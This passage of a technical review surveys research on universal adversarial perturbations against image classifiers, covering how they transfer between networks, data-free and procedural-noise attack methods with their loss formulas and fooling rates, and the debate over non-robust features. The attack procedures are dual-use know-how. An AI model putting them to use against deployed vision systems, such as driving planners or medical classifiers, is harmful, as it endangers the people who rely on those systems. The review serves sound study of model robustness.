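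Even so, a response to a fixed pattern is evidence of an input feature, and A responds to such a pattern without any internal features. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) provides more direct evidence about internal features. Ye and colleagues computed perturbations that moved the activations of a network's last hidden layer away from their original direction, without aiming at any label. The activations for different images gathered around one new direction, and VGG-16 labeled 93% of the perturbed images "brain coral". This is good evidence of a strong internal feature in VGG-16, but it does not show that other networks have the same feature.

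This dominance also depends on how the network was trained. According to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), an undefended ImageNet network assigned nearly all perturbed images the same wrong label, while the predictions of networks trained on adversarial examples were much more varied.

### Transfer between architectures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the five networks not used to compute it. The table gives the fooling rates, rounded to the nearest per cent.

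| Source | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93% | 74% | 40% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| VGG-F | 72% | 94% | 42% | 42% | 48% | 47% |
| VGG-16 | 56% | 63% | 78% | 73% | 57% | 63% |
| VGG-19 | 57% | 64% | 74% | 78% | 54% | 58% |
| GoogLeNet | 44% | 46% | 39% | 40% | 79% | 46% |
| ResNet-152 | 46% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 51% | 84% |

Every perturbation changed the other networks' labels on at least 39% of images. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since Liu and colleagues used random noise more than twice as large and it fooled similar networks less often. The networks must therefore share some sensitivities. But they all learned from ImageNet, so the table cannot show whether those sensitivities come from shared internal features or only from shared data.

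Perturbations seem to transfer better between networks of similar design. The rates are highest between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between CaffeNet and VGG-F, two small networks with eight layers each. As with other attacks, the rates depend on which network is the source. VGG-16's perturbation fooled VGG-F 63% of the time, but VGG-F's fooled VGG-16 only 42% of the time.

Ye and colleagues extended the comparison to vision transformers, which use attention in place of convolution. Perturbations computed directly on each of three transformers fooled that transformer 83% to 93% of the time. Perturbations from convolutional networks fooled the transformers at most 32% of the time, while those from transformers fooled convolutional networks 22% to 57% of the time. Transfer between transformers was 37% or less, so a similar design does not guarantee transfer. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports an even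 sharper divide among four networks that plan a car's route from camera images, with universal perturbations transferring partially within one family of planners and hardly at all between families.

How well a perturbation transfers also depends on the attack method. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that perturbations which work better on the source network also transfer better, but some of its own figures contradict this. A perturbation made on VGG-19 with a 2020 method fooled that network 94% of the time and ResNet-152 only 36.4% of the time. The original algorithm's perturbation fooled VGG-19 less often (77.8%) but ResNet-152 more often (58%).

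### Whether the same feature transfers

Different networks share some of the curved directions that make universal perturbations possible. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* compares the subspaces of these directions for LeNet and for NiN, a network with a different design. Some directions in one subspace lie at very small angles to directions in the other, which is not the case for two random subspaces. The paper reports a similar result for networks trained on ImageNet. This overlap helps explain why the perturbations transfer, but it concerns how the networks respond to inputs and doesn't show how they represent them.

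The "sea lion" perturbations provide a stricter test, because a network that detects the same feature should also give the same label. Zhang and colleagues computed one on each of five networks and tested it on the other four. The perturbations changed 35% to 83% of the labels. VGG-19's perturbation made VGG-16 output "sea lion" 44.5% of the time, and VGG-16's made VGG-19 do so 13.7% of the time. For every other pair, the figure was below 2%. A feature that dominates one network's output can therefore have little influence on another's, even though both learned from the same images. The other networks may still have detected the feature weakly, since these figures reflect only the top label.

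The evidence from dominant labels is more mixed. When Ye and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations separately on nine networks, "brain coral" was the dominant label for VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. This is unlikely to be chance, since there were 1,000 possible labels, and GoogLeNet's design differs considerably from the other two. But the shared label did not come with better transfer. VGG-16's perturbation fooled GoogLeNet 53% of the time, and it fooled ResNet-50, which had a different dominant label, 57% of the time.

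A perturbation that works on more images does not necessarily work on more networks. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with targeted perturbations made for single images, counting only those that had fooled the source network. They tested both kinds on VGG-16 and on a network with the source's architecture trained from different initial weights. The universal perturbations produced the chosen label less often than the single-image ones on both networks, for all ten target labels. The researchers inferred that networks share fewer of the features behind universal perturbations.

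Computing a perturbation on several networks at once makes it transfer more widely. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) tested this on models that analyse images of tissue. As the researchers enlarged the group of models used to compute the perturbation, its effect spread more evenly across models outside the group and weakened on those inside it. They suggest that a larger group steers the perturbation towards features the models share, much as computing attacks on four networks did for Liu and colleagues. Models inside the group still lost markedly more accuracy than those outside, so the perturbations relied partly on the particular models used to make them.

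## Universal perturbations made without training images or for another task

Most of the universal perturbations described so far came from photographs. Some researchers make them without photographs and call them data-free. The attacker doesn't use the target's training images, but still needs a trained source network, whose weights depend on its own training images. Shared data could therefore still be a reason for transfer. Other experiments go further by changing what the source learned from, or by using no source at all.

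### Over-activating the source network

Without images, an attacker cannot check whether a perturbation changes any labels. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, therefore aimed at the network's hidden layers instead of its output. They fed the perturbation δ to the network on its own and adjusted it to make the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. The loss, which the attacker minimises, is

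Loss = −log( l̄₁(δ) · l̄₂(δ) · … · l̄_K(δ) )

Here l̄ᵢ(δ) is the average activation of layer i, measured after the step that typically sets negative values to zero, and K is the number of layers. No pixel of δ may exceed 10 on the 0–255 scale. Because the loss multiplies the layers' average activations, one low value keeps the product small, so δ has to produce high activations in every layer. Adding δ to a photograph creates spurious activations in each layer that disturb the next, and the photograph's own content may eventually no longer determine the label.

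The search starts from a random pattern and follows the gradient. Pixels soon reach the limit, where further updates have no effect, so Mopuri and Garg shrank the pattern to half the allowed range every 300 steps. They used 1,000 held-out images to choose which version to keep, so the procedure did use some images.

The loss depends on activations, but the attacker changes only the input, so this is still an input attack. Its transfer is probably weaker evidence of shared features than the transfer of an attack that changes the activations directly.

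On five ImageNet networks, the perturbations changed between 44% and 82% of the labels of the network used to make them, and an average of 41% of the labels of the other four. Random noise with the same pixel limit changes only about 8% to 13%. For some targets, the choice of source made little difference. For example, the perturbation made with VGG-16 changed 47% of VGG-16's labels, and the one made with GoogLeNet changed 41% of them.

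### From objects to scenes

Mopuri and Garg then tested the perturbations on networks trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Each target had the same design as the source, apart from a slight difference for CaffeNet. The fooling rate changed by 4 percentage points for VGG-16, 6 for GoogLeNet and 19 for CaffeNet. With the original image-based algorithm, it changed by 19, 25 and 30 points.

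The networks thus share weaknesses even though some were trained to recognise objects and others to recognise scenes. They may have learned similar filters from different photographs. But the source and target networks also had nearly the same architecture, and Mopuri and Garg do not say whether training of the Places-205 networks started from ImageNet weights. If it did, those inherited weights might explain the result.

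The image-based algorithm also did worse when its images came from a different dataset than the target model's training data. Using photographs from Places-205, it fooled GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet only 28% of the time, compared with 56% for Fast Feature Fool. Zhang and colleagues later made targeted perturbations from other photo collections with little loss of effectiveness, so this dependence seems specific to the original algorithm.

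### Segmentation and depth estimation

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, presented an improved method called GD-UAP. It replaces each layer's average activation with the Euclidean length of its activations:

Loss = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖₂ · ‖l₂(δ)‖₂ · … · ‖l_K(δ)‖₂ )

A second version deals with a mismatch in input range. During the search, the network's input lies between −10 and 10, but the photographs to which the attacker later adds δ have values from 0 to 255. GD-UAP therefore computes the loss on d + δ, where d is random noise with roughly the range of a photograph. This raised the fooling rate from 59% to 71% for GoogLeNet and from 41% to 65% for VGG-19. The noise has the same mean as the training images, so this version uses a little information about them directly.

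Across six ImageNet networks, this version changed an average of 69% of the source network's labels and 45% of the other networks'. Unusually, ResNet-152's own perturbation fooled it less often (37%) than CaffeNet's (39%) or VGG-F's (41%). If a perturbation made for one network fools another at least as often as the second network's own does, it probably exploits a general weakness rather than one that depends on a close match between the two networks' features.

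Because the loss does not use labels, Mopuri and colleagues could apply it to networks that do not classify whole images, such as segmentation networks, which label every pixel. A common score for segmentation measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. Perturbations made with the noise version cut this score from 46 to 10 out of 100 for a network based on AlexNet, and from 75 to 59 for one based on ResNet-101. Random noise lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

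The depth-estimation networks estimated distances in street scenes from a single image. One based on ResNet-50 was close to the correct depth for 83% of pixels on ordinary images but only 46% on perturbed ones. Always predicting the average depths from the training set would have scored 64%. The accuracy of a version based on VGG fell less, from 80% to 66%.

GD-UAP shows that networks trained for different tasks are vulnerable to the same method, though the reasons could differ from network to network. It does not show that perturbations transfer between tasks, because the researchers computed a new perturbation for each network they attacked. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, had ranked transfer between tasks as harder than transfer between data sets or architectures, and reported no known example.

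### Pseudo-images from the perturbation itself

Random noise lacks the objects and textures that a network learned to recognise. Some data-free methods therefore create synthetic images from the source network's outputs. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) took them from the unfinished perturbation instead, after noticing that the network classified different regions of a perturbation as different objects. DenseNet-121 classified one whole perturbation as "safe", but enlarged crops of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

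At each step, PSP-UAP adds random noise to the current perturbation, cuts ten random regions from the result and enlarges each to full size. It treats these crops as images to attack, adds the perturbation to them, and randomly rotates, rescales or shuffles them. It then adjusts the perturbation to increase the network's activations, using weights meant to favour crops whose predicted labels have so far been hard to disturb.

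The main tests used AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, all convolutional networks from 2015 or earlier. PSP-UAP fooled the network used to make the perturbation 89.95% of the time on average, compared with 70.88% for GD-UAP. PSP-UAP perturbations made on GoogLeNet fooled the other four networks 70.1% of the time on average, slightly more than the 69.6% for TRM-UAP, an earlier data-free method. Those made on ResNet-152 transferred better, fooling the other four networks about 78% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3-Large and Inception-v3, and PSP-UAP transferred better than TRM-UAP between these too.

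Making perturbations without training images may even improve transfer. With ResNet-152 as the source, a strong method that used ImageNet images fooled the source 94% of the time and the other four networks 69%. PSP-UAP, which uses no training images, fooled the source less often (86%) but the other networks more often, possibly because real training images let an attack fit the source's peculiarities. With GoogLeNet as the source, however, the image-based method transferred slightly better.

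Lee and colleagues also made perturbations on two newer networks, ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional, and DeiT3, a vision transformer. The ConvNeXt-B perturbation fooled its source 87% of the time but DeiT3 only 14%. The DeiT3 perturbation fooled DeiT3 less than 10% of the time, yet it changed 43% of the labels of the five older networks. Because the attack failed on its own source, its success elsewhere is poor evidence that the older networks share DeiT3's weaknesses. They may be fragile to many kinds of structured pattern.

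### What the weights carry over

"Data-free" means only that the attacker uses no images while optimising the perturbation. In nearly all of these transfer tests, both the source and target models had been trained on ImageNet. That training shapes the source's weights, so the patterns that activate its layers most strongly will reflect what ImageNet photographs contain.

The crops in PSP-UAP began as random noise, and the attacker supplied no picture of coral, but the optimised pattern came to contain something that DenseNet-121 recognised as brain coral. That information can only have come from the network. Lee and colleagues chose the method's settings by testing them on 1,000 ImageNet training images.

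Data-free transfer between ImageNet networks therefore does not rule out shared training data as the cause. A better test would make the perturbations without anything learned from the target's training data, for example by using a network trained on separately collected images, an untrained network or no network.

### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, varied which images were used to prepare the attack. They trained a generator, a network that takes an image and returns an altered version within the budget. The attacker does not have to run a new search for each image, but the attacks are not strictly universal because the change can differ from image to image. They trained the generator against a fixed classifier, using a loss that favored lowering the classifier's score for the image's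 original label relative to its score for the unaltered image.

Generators trained on paintings or comics worked almost as well on ImageNet photographs as generators trained on ImageNet. Generators trained to fool ResNet-152, and allowed to change each pixel value by at most 10, fooled VGG-16 87% of the time when the training images were paintings, 89% when they were comics and 95% when they came from ImageNet. Among generators trained to fool VGG-16, the comics generator fooled ResNet-152 58% of the time and the ImageNet generator 53%.

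The attack therefore depended little on the generator's training images. But the classifiers that guided it had been trained on ImageNet, as had the targets, so information about ImageNet could still have reached the attack through those classifiers. Naseer and colleagues came closer to ruling this out by using ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The table gives the fooling rates on three ImageNet networks when no pixel could change by more than 16.

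| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChexNet, generator trained on paintings | 66.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| ChexNet, generator trained on comics | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| ChexNet, generator trained on chest X-rays | 62.1% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

Attacks developed against an X-ray classifier therefore disrupt classifiers of ordinary photographs more than noise does. When the generator's images are also X-rays, the advantage over noise is only about 9 percentage points on two of the three targets. At a limit of 10, it shrinks to about 4 points. DenseNet-121 was the least affected target even though it has the same architecture as ChexNet. It was also the least sensitive to noise, so shared architecture may still have some effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

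However, ChexNet is not a clean control, because Naseer and colleagues do not say whether it started from weights trained on ImageNet. If it did, it may have kept filters that the targets also have.

### Patterns made without a network

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, removed the source network altogether. They borrowed two formulas that graphics programmers use to draw textures such as clouds or marble. Perlin noise assigns random slopes to the points of a grid and blends them smoothly in between. The researchers then passed the result S(x, y) through a sine function to turn it into winding bands:

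G(x, y) = sin(2π · φ · S(x, y))

A larger φ makes the bands thinner. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch across the image. Each formula has only four adjustable parameters, and neither contains anything learned from data.

They drew 1,000 random Perlin noise patterns and 1,000 random Gabor noise patterns, limited each to a change of at most 16 per pixel value, and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On Inception v3, the median error rate was 57.7% with the Perlin patterns and 49.1% with the Gabor patterns. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 16 gave an error rate of 27.0%, compared with 22.3% on unaltered images. The structure of the change therefore mattered much more than its size.

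Patterns that worked well on one network usually worked well on the others. The next table shows the error rates for the Perlin pattern that was strongest of the 1,000 on Inception v3.

| Network | Unaltered images | With the Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained with adversarial examples | 20.1% | 45.9% |

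This pattern did not come from a source network, so there are no source features for the targets to share. If it had, the same table would look like strong evidence of transfer. The table does show that the five networks share a weakness, a sensitivity to banded textures. It also shows that random pixel noise is too weak a baseline for judging transfer, because it doesn't account for the effect any structured pattern can have.

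Some of the earlier results look less impressive against this stricter baseline. The Perlin pattern raised ResNet-50's error rate by 51.5 percentage points, so it changed at least that share of the labels. The best ChexNet generator changed 51.8% under the same pixel limit. On Inception v3, the Perlin pattern changed at least 51% of labels and perhaps as many as 73%, depending on how often it replaced one wrong answer with another. With the same limit, TRM-UAP perturbations made on three other networks changed 47% to 58% of Inception v3's labels, and PSP-UAP perturbations changed 74% to 77%. These comparisons are rough, because the studies may have used differently trained copies of the networks and the Perlin pattern was the best of many. They still suggest that optimising on a trained source network makes perturbations more effective, but that a large part of the effect needs no source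 network.

Co and colleagues think procedural noise exploits low-level features. The first layers of networks trained on photographs typically learn filters that respond to stripes and patches of colour, and many of these filters look like the patch in Gabor noise. Co and colleagues attribute the similar results across networks to shared training data, learning algorithms and components such as convolutional layers, but their experiment cannot separate these causes.

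Perlin noise often made the networks label images "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain". The three networks that agreed on "brain coral" in Ye and colleagues' tests may have done so because winding bands look like coral, which would make the shared feature a simple texture. But most procedural patterns did not push images towards one label. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label accounted for at most 10% of images. The patterns seem to disrupt recognition more often than they add a recognisable object.

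The same two kinds of noise also disrupted YOLO v3, which locates objects in images, when it was tested on COCO images. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, by at least half. This is closer to a cross-task attack than GD-UAP's results are, because nobody had optimised the patterns for either task. However, Co and colleagues note that developers often reuse layers trained on ImageNet for other image tasks, so a detector's low-level features may not be independent of a classifier's. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) added two texture formulas, Simplex and Worley noise, and reported stronger attacks than with the earlier ones.

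### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has no learned features, so if perturbations computed on it fooled trained networks, learned features in the source could not be the reason. The result would instead suggest that the transfer comes from the architecture and from statistics that most images share. There is little evidence from such networks, and the closest experiment compares the directions of attacks but does not measure how often they succeed.

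In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) computed attacks on the same images for two fully connected networks with the same architecture but different random weights. On average, the two networks' attack directions were nearly perpendicular, as expected of two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so sharing an architecture did not align the attacks.

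BenShmuel then trained both networks to tell cats from dogs, showing them the images in different orders. After one training step on 128 images, the average angle had fallen below 40°, although both networks still had chance accuracy (50%). Accuracy began to improve only at the third step for one network and the tenth for the other. Convolutional networks showed the same early alignment.

The explanation seems to lie in the first layer. In a fully connected network, a training step changes each first-layer neuron's weights by a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Photographs share broad patterns, so even batches with no images in common can push the weights in related directions. BenShmuel measured the angles between such changes in two networks and found averages of 74° to 76°, where chance would give 89°. Two networks can therefore share attack directions because their weights reflect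 crude image statistics, before either has learned a feature that helps it classify.

BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90° from 180°, so opposite directions count as aligned in the averages. But an attack that points the opposite way would help the target instead of fooling it. The experiments used only two classes at a time and attacks computed for single images, and they did not test an untrained source against a trained target.

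The early alignment may have lasting effects. BenShmuel trained two pairs of convolutional networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, one pair with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 100 times that of the other. Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but the angle between the attacks on a pair's two networks differed greatly from one pair to the other. BenShmuel suspects that larger early steps pull two networks towards similar solutions, though the learning rate could also have had its effect later in training. Either way, how well attacks transfer may depend partly on a training setting that has little effect on accuracy.

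## The experiment that trained classifiers on adversarial perturbations

A perturbation that fools several networks may exploit a shared defect, or it may contain something that helps to recognise the class it imitates. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the second possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trained new networks on perturbed images labelled with the class that the perturbation imitated, not the class pictured, and these networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The researchers concluded that image collections contain patterns that predict the label but that small changes can reverse. In their view, attacks transfer because separately trained networks learn to use similar patterns of this kind.

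### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the budget allows:

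E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because any feature that correlates with the label helps lower the loss.

Suppose that each image consists of only two numbers, both following a bell curve within each class. The first averages +5 in one class and −5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second number predicts the class better: its sign is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the first. Under the formula, the second number has a usefulness of 0.89 and the first 0.71. But an attacker who can change either number by 0.2 can reduce the second number's usefulness to −0.89 and the first's only to 0.68. The second number is therefore a useful, non-robust feature.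 The best linear classifier gives it a weight of 40, compared with 0.2 for the first number, and classifies 99% of unaltered images correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's budget counts a change of 0.2 the same in either number, but relative to the spread of the data, that change is tiny in the first number and very large in the second.

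### Training on relabelled images

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t and compute a targeted attack that makes the network classify the image as t.
3. Label the altered image t, whatever it shows.
4. Train a new network on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with the correct labels.

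On CIFAR-10, the attack could move each image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image, this would change each value by only about 2 on the 0–255 scale, so the new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a random target, so its visible content is almost unrelated to its label. In the fixed version, each class always gets the next class as its target, so every dog is labeled "frog". The fixed version is the harder test because a network that learns from the visible content will call ordinary dogs frogs, and its accuracy on the test images should fall below chance.

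The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on restricted ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

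The example with two numbers shows how the fixed version can work. The attack moves the second number from around +0.1 to around −0.1, and the image gets the label −1. The second number still predicts the labels as it did before, but the first number now points to the class opposite the new label. A linear classifier trained on these data learns a weight of −0.2 for the first number and 40 for the second. The first weight has the wrong sign for unaltered images, but the classifier still gets 91% of them right.

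In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network, one trained on adversarial examples. The new networks then reached only 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. The fixed-target network gave the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, to 65.5% of test images, so it had learned from the visible content. When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new fixed-target network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the correct label to 43.7%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content.

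The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on these results and published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling experiment with their own code.

### Leaked robust features

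With random targets, a network may also learn something about robust features. Suppose that a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change it by only 0.1, which is too little to make a dog look like a cat by this measure. When the labels are random, the feature averages 0 before the attack, both among images labelled "cat" and among those labelled "dog". The attack moves these averages to +0.1 and −0.1. A network can learn from this small but consistent difference and then apply what it learned to unaltered images, where the difference between cats and dogs is ten times as large.

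In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 using the ten features of a robust linear classifier. A new linear classifier trained on the random-target images using only these features classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, which matches the result for restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so the leaked share may be larger than the comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak too.

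With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so Goh found no sign of leakage. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they designed the fixed version partly to deal with this problem. In the example, an attack can move a dog's feature value from −1 to −0.9, but the value still indicates "dog", which the fixed version pairs with the wrong label. The accuracies of 43.7% and 64.4% are therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figures from the random version.

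The fixed-target version also makes up for a weakness in the definition of useful, non-robust features. A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), shows that mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. An attack on such a mixture reverses only the useless part. If all the useful, non-robust features were such mixtures, a network trained on the fixed-target images would connect the robust parts with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. Since the networks did not fail, at least some fragile patterns must predict the label themselves.

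### Learning from another network's mistakes

The new network's training labels are all incorrect, but they match the first network's predictions for the perturbed images. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that this makes the experiment a special case of distillation, which can work without any perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, ran it on the 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it misclassified, labelled with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another experiment, Wallace used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained on those pictures and labels correctly classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits.

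Engstrom and colleagues reply that their experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot simply be recovering the first one's weights. The second network must be learning features from the first, as they had proposed. For example, a mediocre classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a frog. A network that learns this association from the mislabeled horse will classify some real frogs correctly.

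This reply supports the claim that the perturbations contain information about real classes, but Wallace's objection still limits what the experiment shows about transfer. The new network learned from the first network's behaviour, so the two share lineage in the sense used earlier. The result shows that a second network can learn the first one's non-robust features from adversarial perturbations generated with it. The experiment does not test whether two networks would learn the same features if each were trained independently on ordinary images.

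One of Wallace's experiments raises a further doubt. A small network memorised 32 random points with random labels, and a second network trained only on adversarial versions of these points classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Because the labels were random, there was no real pattern to learn, so the second network must have recovered part of the first one's arbitrary decision boundary. However, the points were two-dimensional, and a boundary that 32 points can roughly determine is much simpler than an image classifier's.

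After *Distill*'s commenters looked for another explanation, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gave a geometric one, using cats and guacamole as the two classes. In this account, natural images lie on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and the decision boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attack pushes cats down through the boundary and guacamole up through it, and the experimenter labels the altered cats "guacamole" and the altered guacamole "cat". A new network trained on these images learns that cats lie above and guacamole below. An unaltered cat lies above the altered cats that the network learned to call guacamole, so the network will probably classify it correctly. In this account, the perturbation need not resemble anything that distinguishes real photographs of guacamole from those of cats.

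### The link to transfer

If attacks transfer because networks use similar non-robust features, architectures that learn these features more easily should be more vulnerable to transferred attacks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained each architecture on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each one normally and measured how often attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled it.

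The accuracies lay between 25% and 50% and the transfer rates between 60% and 100%. Architectures that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool, with VGG-16 ranking lowest on both measures. The pattern was similar for targeted attacks. The theory predicts this trend, but the plot has only five points, and one of them is for ResNet-50, the source architecture. Part of the trend may reflect how closely each design resembles a ResNet-50. All five also learned from the same collection of photographs, so the plot cannot show whether networks with different training data share these features.

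A stronger test is to remove the transfer and see what else disappears. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did this by computing attacks on one ResNet-18 while holding the answers of ten others in place. The attack minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where L is the loss, x′ is the altered image, f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others, which had the same design and training data but different initial weights. The first term pulls f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct label y. Nakkiran then tried the attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in computing them, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. The last two columns of the table give the results for the network trained on the altered images.

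| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on source | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the network they were made for almost every time but hardly ever transferred to others. A new network trained on them learned nothing about the correct labels. It learned from the visible content instead and gave most test images the shifted label. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples are merely bugs, meaning quirks of one network that reflect nothing in the data. Even networks with the same data, design and training method have such weaknesses that they don't share.

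Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and say that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They see the result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also did not help a new network learn the real classes. When they added Nakkiran's data to the plot of the five architectures, the new point fitted the trend. They also use the result against the distillation argument, because the source network assigned these images their training labels too, yet the new network did not learn to recognize the real classes. Nakkiran's attacks also push images across the source network's boundary, which is a similar problem for the geometric explanation.

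The second term of Nakkiran's formula, however, rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident in the correct label. The perturbations may therefore have strengthened the features of the original class, which the new training set pairs with the wrong label. If so, the perturbations were misleading, and the very low accuracy of 2.5% does not prove that they contained nothing useful.

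The table also shows that, with ordinary attacks under the max norm, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Ilyas and colleagues had used a Euclidean limit and found that the network followed the perturbation more often, by 43.7% to 16.2%. How much a network relies on non-robust features in this experiment seems to depend on the kind of attack and its settings.

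Nakkiran also showed how a weakness specific to one model can arise. In a toy problem, a ResNet-18 learned to tell all-black images from all-white ones, using training data with slightly noisy pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The ResNet was robust after one pass through the 10,000 training images, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image. This kind of overfitting is one possible source of bugs, and superposition may be another.

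### How widely networks share non-robust features

Theoretical work gives reason to expect independent networks to learn non-robust features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that when robust features in the data are sparse and non-robust features are dense, ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust ones. But there may be many such features, and two networks need not learn the same ones.

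Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) studied this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, using another technique from Ilyas and colleagues. The technique changes a randomly chosen image until it produces the same response in the last hidden layer of a chosen network as another image, x, and then gives the changed image x's label. In principle, only the features that the chosen network uses connect the changed image to its label, so another network can classify it correctly only by using similar features.

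A separately trained ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of these CIFAR-10 images correctly when the chosen network was an ordinary ResNet-50. The figure rose to 79.9% when the chosen network had trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 1/16, but fell to 56.3% at a budget of 1. Springer and colleagues infer that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones, and they found that slightly robust networks also make better source models for attacks. However, the comparison may understate how widely networks share non-robust features, because images made with an ordinary network still look much like the random image they started from, and its visible content may have misled the second network.

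Springer and colleagues also question how separate robust and non-robust features are. A non-robust feature might be a statistical accident of the data set, but it might also be a small part of something recognisable, such as the texture of a dog's nose. If so, the robust feature for a whole dog and the non-robust feature for its nose would be entangled. One network might rely on noses and another on ears, which would help explain why both recognise dogs but some attacks fool only one of them.

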